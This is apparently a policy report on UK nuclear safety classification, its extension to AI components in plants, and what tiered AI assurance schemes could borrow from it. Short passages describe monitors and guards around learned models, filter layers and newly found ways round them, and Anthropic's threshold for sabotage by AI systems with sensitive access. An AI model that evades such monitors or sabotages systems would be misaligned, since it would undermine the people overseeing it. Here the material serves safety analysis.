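In the fuel pool case, ONR accepted the original design only after the company had spent significant time and money. The filters reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the reduction is about what an average person in Britain receives from all sources of radiation in 20 minutes.

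These examples don't show what share of a power station's cost comes from regulation, let alone from classification. In its interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) cited growing evidence that some countries build nuclear projects for about half the British cost. It said regulation may explain a substantial part of the gap, alongside engineering, skilled labour and supply chains. But Flamanville 3, which has neither the third control system nor the higher class of cooling, also went far over budget.

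A small market can also raise prices and drive away suppliers. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) attributes the loss of skills to the 22 years between the start of Sizewell B and the start of building at Hinkley Point C, and says the country is now paying to rebuild its supply chain. A manufacturer that sells ten special valves every twenty years has little reason to maintain a nuclear quality system. Simplifying the requirements for Class 1 valves would help, and so would ordering them more regularly.

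### The Taskforce's case for reform

The government set up the Taskforce in 2025, led by the economist John Fingleton, to find ways to deliver civil and military nuclear projects faster and at lower cost without reducing safety. In its interim report that August, the Taskforce found British regulation generally effective at securing safety, but slow and costly, "often for marginal benefit". In the final report that November, Fingleton concluded that regulators often made decisions out of proportion to the risk and put process ahead of results.

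Fingleton describes a ratchet. One plant is built to an unusually cautious design, which inspectors and companies come to regard as good practice. The next plant then has to match it, although the risk hasn't changed. He gives the example of ONR, which lowered some of its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the harm from radiation had hardly changed.

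The same thing could happen to classes, because ONR based its example charts on the average of companies' existing schemes. If each company tended to choose the higher category to avoid an argument, the average would rise and make the next company's caution look normal.

None of the review's 47 recommendations directly changes the categories or classes, but several would affect them indirectly. Fingleton wants ONR to review all its guidance, including the document on classification, so that companies stop treating it as a list of requirements. He also wants companies to stop applying nuclear standards to ordinary hazards just because the hazards are on a nuclear site.

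Fingleton's proposal on the law could affect individual classes more. He reports that, in practice, people apply the current test of gross disproportion as a multiple. Near the limit of tolerable risk, a company can refuse an improvement only if it costs ten times the benefit, and the multiple falls to one where the risk is already very low.

Suppose a company could move a pump from Class 2 to Class 1 for £30 million. The change would reduce the chance of a severe accident from 3 in a million to 1 in a million a year for 60 years. If an accident would cost £50 billion, the benefit is about £6 million (2 in a million × 60 × £50 billion), a fifth of the cost. The company would have to make the change if a cost were grossly disproportionate only above ten times the benefit, but could refuse if the threshold were three times. Fingleton would replace this test with a simpler one of whether a cost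 is proportionate, which would make refusal easier.

Fingleton found that British companies often use probabilistic safety analysis to estimate the benefit of a safety measure but seldom compare that benefit with the cost. Most of their arguments are qualitative, which makes it difficult for a company to show an inspector that a higher class isn't worth the money.

### The response from government and ONR

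The government accepted all the recommendations in principle in November 2025 and published its plans in March 2026. It aims to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. It plans to define gross disproportion in law, which might change the test less than Fingleton proposed. It also asked an expert panel to clarify what level of nuclear risk is tolerable. Legal dose limits will stay the same, as will the standard assumption that even a small dose carries some risk.

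The government also intends to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions. None of these affects how much harm would follow if a cooling function failed, so they should not affect the function's category. They could reasonably affect how long ONR takes to reach a decision, or how it weighs delay against a small improvement in safety.

ONR has begun to simplify its guidance, and its June 2026 guide on safety cases replaced two older ones. It has also adopted a policy that encourages inspectors to focus their time where the risk is greatest.

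ONR's *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (2025) accepted part of the criticism. ONR agreed that companies seldom challenge its decisions, although it has published procedures for doing so. An independent review of its culture, which ONR commissioned in 2023, praised its expertise and professionalism but found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion. ONR defended its independent assessment of safety as essential to protecting the public. It also pointed out that it had judged the French standards behind the EPR broadly acceptable, and had assessed the AP1000 largely from documents written for US regulators.

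One of Fingleton's own examples supports the view that companies cause some of the excess. A company told him it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator wouldn't like it. The regulator, which Fingleton doesn't name, told him nobody had asked.

Defenders of the existing system also argue that inspectors use ONR's lowest dose figures only to decide when to stop asking for improvements, so the figures don't force companies to spend money. Fingleton replies that ONR called them "objectives" and said they reflected modern standards, so people naturally treated them as targets. ONR's draft now uses a different name for them, but that alone won't change how companies behave.

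Others would look for savings elsewhere. Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition*, a safety consultancy's commentary on the interim report, recommends building a series of stations to one design that ONR licenses only once. Adelard considers this more realistic in the short term. It would spread the cost of a higher class over many reactors without lowering the class of any equipment. It would work across borders only if countries classified equipment in compatible ways. US and Canadian regulators have started to compare their methods in NRC and CNSC's *Classification and Assignment of Engineering Design Rules to Structures, Systems, and Components* (2025).

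### Sharp steps between classes

Any scheme with only a few ranks treats some similar items very differently. On ONR's on-site chart, a function whose failure would give a worker a dose of 1.9 millisieverts could be in Category C, while one whose failure would give 2.1 millisieverts would be in Category B. At the least reliable end of each matching class, the equipment for the Category C function could fail once in 10 demands, and the equipment for the Category B function once in 100. A dose difference of about 10% therefore changes the acceptable failure rate tenfold.

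Several features of the British scheme soften this. Analysts choose the higher category when a result is uncertain and close to a boundary, and can then adjust it for factors the chart leaves out. The reliability ranges of neighbouring classes meet, so a good Class 3 pump may be almost as reliable as a weak Class 2 pump. The requirements also don't all change at the same boundary, as the comparison of valves and software showed.

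Some steps between classes will always remain because a company can't buy half a spare pump. Probabilistic analysis can show whether a step matters in a particular case. If the plant's total risk is almost the same with either class, the company has a good reason to consider the cheaper one.

### Pressure to argue a class down

A company that already owns a Class 3 pump has a reason to argue that Class 3 is enough. Ranking the safety function before classifying the equipment makes that harder to argue, and an inspector can check the dose and frequency used to set the category.

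Probabilistic analysis provides another check, but only if the failure rate in the model changes with the class. If a fault happens once in 100 years and a Class 2 pump fails once in 500 demands, the two coincide once in 50,000 years. If the company substitutes a Class 3 pump that fails once in 50 demands, they coincide once in 5,000 years. An analyst who left the old failure rate in the model would see no increase in risk. Inspectors therefore need to ask where the failure rate came from as well as what the model predicts.

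### Why engineers choose too high a class

An engineer who puts a pump in too low a class may be blamed for an accident, while putting it in too high a class usually only adds expense that someone else pays for. Fingleton finds the same imbalance throughout the industry, where the system punishes failure but can't reward success. Companies often find it easier to add a safety measure than to defend its absence to an inspector, and many contracts reimburse their costs plus a profit.

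Putting too many items in high classes can also make a plant less safe. If inspectors have 1,000 hours to examine 50 Class 1 items, they can spend 20 hours on each. If cautious engineers double the number of Class 1 items, the inspectors have only 10 hours for each, including those that matter most. Extra tests take equipment out of service, and longer safety cases are harder for operators to use. Fingleton compares the problem with the findings of the official inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, which killed 14 people. That inquiry also criticised the complexity of safety cases.

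The usual probabilistic check doesn't fully correct this bias. In EDF and AREVA's method, a pump that needs to be more reliable than its class implies may move up a class, but one that could safely be less reliable stays in its class. ONR allows probabilistic analysis to support a lower class in some cases, but a company has to choose to argue for it.

Companies could run the check in both directions. Analysts would give each item in a high class the failure rate of the class below and see how much the plant's risk rose. They would then have to test all the items that raised it only slightly together, since many small increases can add up to a large one. An item that passed both tests could still need its high class for another reason, such as an accident that the model doesn't cover, but an engineer would have to write that reason down.

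## How does the scheme treat artificial intelligence in a nuclear plant?

An AI component is classed by the function it serves, as a pump or an ordinary computer is. But nobody has yet found a way to produce Class 1 evidence for a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training data instead of written instructions. British regulators and their advisers therefore favour relying only lightly on such a model and surrounding it with simpler protection.

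### A model that trips a reactor and one that plans maintenance

If a safety case relies chiefly on a learned model to detect faults from a reactor's instruments and shut the reactor down, that function is in Category A and the model is in Class 1. A model that suggests when to service the air conditioning in an office block needs no class.

Many maintenance models fall between the two. In the earlier example, an emergency pump can drop from the Class 2 range to the Class 3 range if staff test it yearly instead of monthly. A model whose output led staff to test less often could therefore make the pump less reliable without controlling it.

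*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives a less obvious example. An AI system analyses a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and each stop can trip the reactor. If reactor trips rise from one every two years to two a year, the protection system has to act four times as often. An analyst who looked only at the turbine would probably not assign the AI system a class.

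For AI, the three regulators advise companies to start from existing nuclear standards, find where those standards don't fit, and add protection to cover the gaps. They don't propose a new scheme. In a 2021 report for ONR, Adelard similarly found ONR's principles sound, but said the supporting guidance would need interpreting before anyone could apply it to AI.

### Can anyone check the output in time?

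The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and by how much the system does without a person. Where a failure would be serious, the classification depends on whether people can verify the output before anyone acts on it. They usually can when AI helps to design or maintain a safety system, but they may not have time when AI controls or protects the plant directly.

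Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which ONR commissioned, also considers whether a monitor or a person would notice the failure. It rates an AI failure with a significant effect on safety as medium risk if it is easy to detect and high risk if it isn't.

British categories don't explicitly account for autonomy or detectability, and they don't need to. If a reactor has to shut down, the harm from failing to do so is the same whether a person or a model makes the decision. But a reliable human check can reduce how much the safety case relies on the model, which may justify a lower class for it. The check then becomes a safety measure too, and the company has to show that it works.

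That may be hard to show. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in 100 cases and an engineer catches nine out of ten of these errors, so dangerous advice gets through in one case in 1,000. If years of good advice make the engineer less attentive and the catch rate falls to half, it gets through in one case in 200, although the model hasn't changed. The three regulators warn about this complacency, and also about the opposite problem of staff distrusting and second-guessing a sound system.

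### What ONR tried in its sandboxes

ONR has explored possible uses of AI in two regulatory sandboxes, where regulators and companies work through a proposed use before anyone seeks permission for it. ONR ran the first sandbox with the Environment Agency. ONR's *End-of-project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023) names the two cases in that sandbox: a robot working in a glovebox (a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material) and AI that supports or challenges claims about the strength of structures.

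The pilot produced practical warnings that training data with a different amount of noise can make a model's results worse, and that a robot's behaviour can drift as its motors age. Users therefore need to know the system's limits, and the company needs to monitor it for drift.

The second sandbox ran for seven months and ended in March 2026. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes three applications, all models that developers train on labelled examples and then do not change.

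| Application | What the model does | Performance | What else protects people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld radiographs | Sorts films into "cleared" and "with defects", then judges which defects need action | Target: find 90% of actionable defects, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews the films with actionable defects and a sample of the others |
| Radioactive sludge | Estimates from video of falling drops how runny the sludge is | Preliminary target: at least two drops right in every three | Qualified staff decide how far to fill each storage skip |
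| Waste sorting | Picks out particular items | About 80% detection so far | A separate gamma detector checks the items picked out |

The weld project involves Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C. Its target, a 10% miss rate, matches the current industry standard and is about the weakest that Class 3 allows. Under the test rule for software, a model would meet this target if it found 29 actionable defects out of 29. Even 29 examples of each type of defect may be hard to collect, because good manufacturers produce few bad welds. ONR suggests considering artificial images or data from other applications. The developers also train and test the models without any images of normal welds, so their tests may not show much about how often the models would reject a sound one.

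Sampling the cleared films provides limited protection. Suppose 100 welds have actionable defects, the model misses ten, and the radiographer re-examines one cleared film in 20. The chance that none of the ten is in the sample is 60%. Over thousands of welds, sampling could show that the model was getting worse, but most of the missed defects would still reach the plant, where other layers of protection would have to deal with them.

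In waste sorting, the danger depends on which items the model looks for. If it picks low-level items out of more radioactive waste, a missed item only takes up expensive storage. If it picks the more radioactive items out of low-level waste, a missed item goes to the wrong place, and a detector that checks only the items picked out won't find it. The existing manual process makes no such errors, and the operator wants to sort faster without introducing any.

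The companies have strong reasons to continue. ONR cites possible savings of about £20 million on weld inspection for a typical new power station, £100 million to £500 million on sludge, and more than £400 million on sorting.

ONR found no fundamental reason why these concepts would conflict with British regulation. It said this finding was not a formal regulatory position, and that each project would still have to show its detailed design was safe. In some of the cases, the model played only a small part and other steps would partly make up for its mistakes. ONR's finding is therefore weak evidence about any AI system on which safety chiefly depends.

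### The evidence a learned model would need

Software needs evidence of excellent production and a separate examination of the finished product. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains why both are difficult for a learned model. The paper assumes that training stops before the model enters service, because it is probably infeasible to show that every later change would be safe.

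A model that checks images of welds can't be given a complete specification. If a furnace must trip at 500 °C, anyone can work out the right response to any temperature, but nobody can write down the right answer for every possible image of a weld. Adelard points out that a company that could do so could probably write an ordinary program instead. The training data therefore serve as the specification. If the radiographers who labelled the images disagreed about faint defects, the specification includes their disagreement, and testers can't always tell whether the model has failed.

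In a conventional program, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. A learned model's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers set by training, and usually no single number corresponds to a requirement. Code coverage also loses much of its value. A simple neural network does almost the same arithmetic on every image, so one test may run nearly every line of code but reveal very little about how the network will handle other images. Static analysis can still show that the program running the model won't crash.

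**Representative tests.** There are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images ten pixels square, far too many to test. Adelard warns that a model may respond very differently to two similar inputs, so testers can't assume that it will handle the cases between those they have tried.

Statistical testing avoids that assumption by drawing demands at random, and the arithmetic is the same for a learned model as for any other system. To claim with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10 demands, testers need only 44 tests without a failure. But they must also show that their test demands match those of the plant, and they need a reliable way to judge each answer. In 2024 CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC said that no method existed to quantify an AI component's probability of failure. The regulators probably had these conditions in mind as much as the number of tests.

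When programmers correct an ordinary program, they can often show which functions the change affects. But retraining a model to recognise one more kind of defect can change its response to every image, including those it used to classify correctly. Adelard concludes that developers have to repeat all the tests after retraining. ONR says that not every change needs complete revalidation, which is reasonable for a new display screen but harder to defend for a retrained model. A model can also become less accurate without any update, for example when the plant changes its X-ray source.

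These gaps matter more as the class rises.

| Class | Usual starting claim | Prospects for a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 failure in 10 demands | Plausible for a narrow task with realistic test data and a clear right answer |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | Difficult: the number of tests is manageable, but code analysis explains little of the behaviour |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | No accepted method: ONR expects a comparison with a specification that the company can't fully write |

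The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above, not an ONR rule. It is consistent with Adelard's route map, in which Adelard expects the first AI systems in low-integrity uses within one to five years and AI in control rooms within three to ten. Adelard also suggests that ONR consider replacing the two legs with more detailed arguments about particular properties of a system.

Adelard opposes sorting AI systems into fixed levels by how hard they are to assure, because the difficulty depends on the type of model and changes as research advances. This position needn't conflict with the three classes, which rank systems by how much they matter. But two Class 3 models may take very different amounts of work to assure, so a company can't estimate that work from the class alone.

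### Putting simple protection around the model

Regulators and consultants favour making only a modest claim for the learned model and relying on simpler, independent equipment to prevent harm. The three regulators suggest using conventional systems to limit the model's inputs and outputs, so that people can trust the whole arrangement without trusting the model. Adelard distinguishes guards, which set hard limits, from monitors, which check the model's decisions.

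Suppose a learned controller adjusts the electric furnace to save energy. A guard caps the power it can request, and the Class 1 trip and Class 2 bursting discs stay in place. If the controller still overheats the furnace once a year, the trip fails once in 1,000 demands and the discs fail once in 100, the furnace ruptures about once in 100,000 years. The same reasoning applied to the experimental reactor discussed earlier, whose control computer could be in a lower class because the protection was in higher ones.

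A controller that overheats the furnace every year would still be a poor one, because it would fail ten times as often as is allowed for even the least reliable Class 3 equipment, and the trip would have to act far too often. With a better controller or a tighter cap, the trip would have to act less often. But as Adelard points out, tight enough restrictions could remove the benefit of using AI.

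The model can also act first, as in one of Adelard's examples, where an AI trip has a conventional system or an operator as a backup. The model might detect a fault earlier than a fixed temperature limit would, and the conventional trip could still be the principal means even though it acts second. The model would still need some assurance, because every false alarm stops the plant and staff have to restart it.

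Simple protection works best when a simple measurement can reveal danger, as when a thermometer shows that a furnace is too hot, whatever the controller is doing. No such measurement can show that a model has misread a radiograph. For cases that conventional equipment can't monitor, Adelard suggests that a simpler and more understandable model, such as a decision tree, could veto the main one. Adelard limits this to uses where failure would do limited harm, for instance because the equipment can return to a safe state.

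Copies of a model also share its mistakes. If ten reactors use the same model to plan maintenance, one bad recommendation could weaken the same equipment at all ten. The three regulators warn of this kind of common cause failure, which a safety case for a single reactor could easily miss.

### What is in use

Most of these arrangements are still proposals. In April 2024 ONR said it was already regulating early uses of AI, but that no civil nuclear site in Britain used AI to deliver critical safety or security functions. Two years later, it knew of only a few examples of AI in operation internationally, especially in support of safety-related functions.

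Among the sandbox applications, the sorting model already has a measured detection rate, but the sludge team had not yet assembled its training data. The regulators' and consultants' papers describe possible uses of AI to initiate trips, control the plant and give advice in control rooms.

The IAEA has published an introduction to AI in nuclear power that covers data, explanation and the role of people. ONR chairs work on another IAEA document, on safety and security, which was still in preparation in April 2026. In 2024 the three regulators thought it unlikely that agreed AI standards for the nuclear industry would arrive soon.

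ONR has become slightly more optimistic. In 2026 it reported that research had not found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. But it saw signs that a well-designed arrangement around the AI could make an adequate safety case possible in some applications.

### When AI helps to write the safety case

AI can affect a plant without being installed there. An engineer might use a language model to summarise test records, list possible faults or draft part of a safety argument. In its 2026 draft principles, ONR asks the owner of the safety case to oversee such material and make sure it is fit for purpose. If AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis, the safety case should disclose this.

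The draft doesn't define "substantial", so companies will have to decide for themselves what counts. The term presumably covers producing the list of faults that the plant must survive, but not correcting an engineer's grammar. The licence holder remains responsible for the case either way.

ONR also leaves open whether to grade an AI tool by the class of the equipment it helps to justify. The argument for doing so is that a false statement about a Class 1 valve can leave a weak valve in service, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The argument against is that a language model could never meet Class 1 software standards, so a strict rule would stop an engineer from using one even to summarise a document that a colleague could check in ten minutes.

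CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC offer a middle position. They ask whether a tool could introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output by other means. A company could use the class to set how thorough that verification must be, without requiring the tool itself to meet the class's standard.

| Use of AI for a Class 1 valve | Likely error | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
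| Summarise the test records | A wrong or invented result | Compare every figure with the records |
| List the ways the valve could fail | A missing failure | Ask an engineer to make a separate list before seeing the AI's |
| Estimate the dose if the valve fails | A result that is too low | Repeat the calculation by another method |

A failure missing from the list is the hardest error to notice, because nothing in a well-written list of 30 failures prompts a reviewer to look for a 31st.

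When a company uses a model to estimate doses, it should base the level of checking on the highest class the valve could plausibly need, not the class that comes out of the analysis. If the model wrongly estimates a 200 mSv dose as 1 mSv, the function may fall into Category C and the valve into Class 3. If the company based its checks on that class, a serious underestimate would lead to less checking of the calculation that produced it.

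The check also has to be independent of the tool. If a supplier uses a language model to write its software tests and the independent team uses the same model to look for gaps, both may overlook the same fault. ONR supports trials of language models in its own regulatory work, so inspectors could eventually miss the same faults as the companies they regulate.

Some uses of AI will be harder to trace. Adelard expects commercial products to contain more and more code written by language models. ONR's proposed disclosure covers AI used to produce the safety case, so a company that buys a smart sensor would have to ask the manufacturer how it wrote the sensor's code.

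## What can tiered assurance of AI systems take from the nuclear scheme?

The most useful idea to borrow is that each safeguard should have its own class, based on how much people's safety depends on it. Existing AI schemes mostly rank a use or a model and then call for safeguards, without setting how reliable each safeguard must be. The nuclear scheme's failure rates are harder to borrow, because AI models change often and some users try to bypass the safeguards.

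### What the existing tiers rank

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, ranks AI systems mainly by intended use. It bans a few uses and treats others, such as selecting job applicants, as high-risk. A company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose.

The EU has postponed these duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as lifts.

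The Act has a separate tier for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a rough proxy for capability. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

Anthropic and OpenAI, two US developers, also have voluntary schemes for the most severe harms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds:

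- helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons of known kinds;
- replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets;
- automating, or dramatically speeding up, the work of large research teams.

Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument at each threshold that its models won't lead to catastrophe. It lists its own plans separately because it won't commit to following the recommendations in full if its competitors don't.

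OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development too.

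| Scheme | What it ranks | What a higher rank triggers | Who applies the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, specific uses | Intended use | Risk management, records, human oversight, accuracy | The supplier, subject to checks by authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Capability, with training computation as a proxy | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | The developer or the European Commission |
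| Anthropic | Capability and, for sabotage, reliance and access | A strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Capability in three areas | Safeguards before release (High) or during development too (Critical) | OpenAI's management, with advice from an internal group |

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its April 2025 framework, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. By then it had an unreleased model, Astra, near the framework's top level, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over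 potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). ONR likewise expects uncertain cases near a boundary to be given the higher category. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rank on 1 September.

### A rank for the model but not for each safeguard

The AI schemes mostly rank only a whole use or a whole model, whereas the nuclear scheme also ranks each safeguard. A developer whose model reaches High capability knows that it needs adequate safeguards, but the rank doesn't show which safeguard matters most or how often that safeguard is allowed to fail. A critical commentary on the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, similarly argues that the framework commits OpenAI to little without a stated level of assurance.

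Anthropic moved closer to the nuclear structure in October 2024. Its term "AI Safety Level" had referred to either a model or the safeguards around it. Anthropic introduced separate thresholds for what a model can do and used the levels only for safeguards, much as ONR separates categories from classes. But each level still covered a whole package of measures.

Anthropic (2026) describes one such package, which it planned in 2024 to prevent misuse. It has four layers: controls on who gets access, filters that check requests and answers immediately, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways round the filters. An ONR inspector would ask which layer is the principal means of stopping a dangerous answer. That layer would need the strongest evidence, and the company couldn't excuse weakness in that layer by pointing to the other three.

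The schemes also differ in whether a company can take other companies' behaviour into account. When Anthropic decides whether to go ahead with a model, it may consider the risk that competitors' models already pose. A nuclear company can't use worse pumps at another plant as a reason to lower the category of its own cooling function. Anthropic does promise to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, which at least lets outsiders see both the absolute risk and the risk relative to competitors.

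### Borrowing from safety engineering, and the objections

ISO and the IEC tried to connect AI with safety integrity levels in a 2024 technical report, *Functional safety and AI systems*. The report classifies AI by its role in a safety function and, separately, by how far it can meet existing safety standards. This partly answers Adelard's objection to fixed levels, because the classification by role doesn't depend on how hard the AI is to assure.

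Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the 1998 paper on safety-critical computers, returned to the subject with John Rushby in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They think it is infeasible to understand a learned component as completely as traditional assurance requires, so they would trust it as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems, some built to a high standard. Regulators favour the same arrangement for AI in nuclear plants.

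Anthropic's experience is the best evidence against tiers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in 2023 required safeguards for each capability level, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. By March 2025, Anthropic had concluded that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In the current policy, it calls a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and asks for arguments instead.

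The first of these objections applies to ranking whole models, because a model that is good at biology and poor at hacking has no sensible single rank. It applies much less to ranking functions, because "keep weapon-making instructions from malicious users" and "prevent unauthorised break-ins" can be in different categories for the same model.

The objection to fixed lists also has limited force against the British scheme, because a nuclear company chooses its own methods and defends them in a safety case. Anthropic's move from lists to arguments therefore brings it closer to ONR's practice. The main thing missing is an inspector with the legal power to reject those arguments. Anthropic accepts that outside bodies should probably decide which arguments are adequate, but for now its own executives do. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone at the company, acknowledges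 that Anthropic can also rewrite the policy.

### An illustration: a model that proposes drug doses

The following example and its numbers are invented, and its categories are only one way to adapt the nuclear ones. A hospital uses a learned model to propose hourly doses of a drug, which a pump delivers. An overdose could kill the patient within minutes, while too small a dose causes lasting injury over several hours. A limiter in the pump, a short conventional program, blocks any dose above a maximum for the patient's weight. A bedside monitor stops the pump if the patient reacts badly and calls a nurse if the drug isn't working.

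The model makes 100,000 proposals a year, and one in 10,000 is a lethal overdose. That makes ten a year.

| Function | Harm if nothing delivers it | Demand | Category | Principal means | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a lethal dose from reaching the patient | Death | Ten times a year | A | Limiter, Class 1 | Monitor, Class 2 |
| Correct a dose that is too small | Lasting injury | Once a week | B | Monitor and nurse, Class 2 | Ward round, Class 3 |
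| Adjust the dose within the safe range | Mild, temporary side effects | Continuous | C | Model, Class 3 | None |

The model chooses every dose, so under ONR's usual starting point it would be the principal means of preventing overdoses and would belong in Class 1. The hospital couldn't produce the evidence Class 1 requires, so it relies mainly on the limiter. The designers of the experimental reactor likewise relied on falling rods when they couldn't show that the control computer was reliable enough.

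ONR judges equipment in continuous use by failures per year, and ten lethal proposals a year is 100 times the most that Class 3 allows. The supplier therefore could not claim Class 1 performance on the grounds that only one proposal in 10,000 is lethal. The hospital should give the model no credit for preventing overdoses, and treat its errors as faults that the limiter has to stop. For fine adjustments, where a mistake does little harm, the example counts each proposal as a separate demand.

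If the limiter fails once in 1,000 demands, a lethal dose gets past it once in 100 years. If the monitor fails independently once in 100 demands, a lethal dose gets past both once in 10,000 years. The hospital needs different evidence for each claim.

| Safeguard | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limiter, Class 1 | 1 failure in 1,000 demands | A complete specification; tests of every path through the program; a separate team's examination of the finished version; 4,600 realistic overdoses, all blocked; a demonstration that no single failure disables it |
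| Monitor and nurse, Class 2 | 1 in 100 | Tests of every branch; checks by people who didn't write the program; 460 simulated faults, all detected; timed exercises with nurses |
| Model, Class 3 | 1 in 10 | 44 representative cases, all of which pharmacists judge correct; records of the training data |

The test numbers are for 99% confidence. The nurse may be the weakest part of the Class 2 claim, since a nurse who missed one alarm in 20 would make it false even if the monitor were perfect. The hospital might have to send each alarm to two people.

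The limiter also needs the patient's weight. Suppose a child weighs 7 kg and the hospital's records show 70 kg. If the model and the limiter both use that record, the model's proposed dose will be ten times too high and the limiter will allow it. Under the support-service rule, the source of the weight belongs in Class 1 with the limiter. A nurse could weigh the child and enter the figure directly into the pump, or the children's ward could use pumps with a lower fixed maximum.

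A reactor is normally safer once it has shut down, but a patient whose dose is blocked may deteriorate. The limiter should therefore switch to a modest standard dose and alert staff, and its designers must also count false alarms as failures.

None of the AI schemes would lead the hospital through these steps. The EU AI Act would rank the dosing tool as a whole and give no separate rank to a limiter that contains no AI. The dangers that Anthropic and OpenAI track don't include wrong doses.

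### Harm and demand without a radiation dose

Nuclear analysts can compare a leaking tank with a failed pump because they can measure the consequences of both as a radiation dose in millisieverts. AI systems can cause deaths, fraud, wrongful arrests and lost jobs, and there is no agreed scale for comparing these harms.

ONR's *Functional Categorisation and Classification of Security Structures, Systems and Components* (2022) uses a separate scale for each of three security threats. It rates theft of nuclear material by how easily someone could turn the material into a weapon, sabotage by how much radiological harm it could do, and leaks of sensitive information by how far the information could help an attacker. All three scales lead to the same three categories. An AI regulator could likewise write a separate scale for each kind of harm. Anthropic uses a familiar event to mark its threshold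 for new weapons, which it sets at consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

Legislators or the public would first have to decide how many wrongful arrests belong in the same category as one death, because engineers have no special authority to decide that.

Frequency is often unknown as well, because a new AI system has no record of how often it fails. The hospital could run the model for a while without acting on its proposals. If pharmacists found two lethal doses in 20,000 proposals, the best estimate would be one in 10,000, but the true rate could be as high as one in 3,200 (at 95% confidence). There might then be about 30 demands a year on the limiter instead of ten.

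If even a trial is impossible, a company can leave frequency out. ONR does this for functions that a plant needs all the time, and in security it gives most weight to the size of the vulnerability and the consequences of a successful attack. The disadvantage is that this puts more functions in the top category. If the hospital treated every conceivable error as certain to happen, it would have to build Class 1 protection against some that might never occur.

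### One model with many jobs

Suppose the hospital buys a general-purpose model to propose doses, summarise records and write letters. Engineers could split the shielding tank between classes because its parts do separate jobs. A model uses largely the same parameters for every task, so they could not put letter-writing in Class 3 and dosing in Class 1. If the hospital relied on the model to prevent overdoses, the whole model would need Class 1 evidence.

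The best reply is to give the important function to something else, as the hospital does with the limiter. The model's class then depends on the most important job that remains. The developer can't do this alone, because it doesn't know how every customer will use the model. Nuclear companies have the same difficulty with smart sensors and have to justify each use separately.

A simple limiter works poorly when the danger lies in the information a model can provide. It can compare a dose with a maximum, but no simple rule separates a dangerous question about viruses from a medical student's homework question. Anthropic's filters are themselves learned models, so its safeguards include no obvious candidate for Class 1.

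This may be one of the rare cases in which ONR would accept several weaker systems in place of a strong one. Its security guide takes a similar approach to dishonest employees, against whom no single measure gives full protection. The company may need to record both the class of each measure and the higher class that the combination has to achieve. For Anthropic's four layers, this would mean setting a target for the combination and testing for attacks that defeat several layers at once.

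### Copies and updates

Every copy of a model has the same flaws. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the dosing tool, and at each one a lethal dose gets past both the limiter and the monitor once in 10,000 years. Across all the hospitals, this would happen about once every ten years. Each hospital could find its own risk acceptable even though the supplier expected several deaths over the product's life. The supplier, or a regulator, would therefore have to classify the limiter by the total risk across all hospitals.

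If a faulty update made lethal proposals ten times as common, the 1,000 hospitals would receive about 1,900 in a week, and about two would get past the limiters. If the supplier installed the update at ten hospitals first, those hospitals would receive about 19 that week instead of the usual two, and the chance that one got past a limiter would be about 2%. The limiters' records would show the increase without anyone having to review each proposal.

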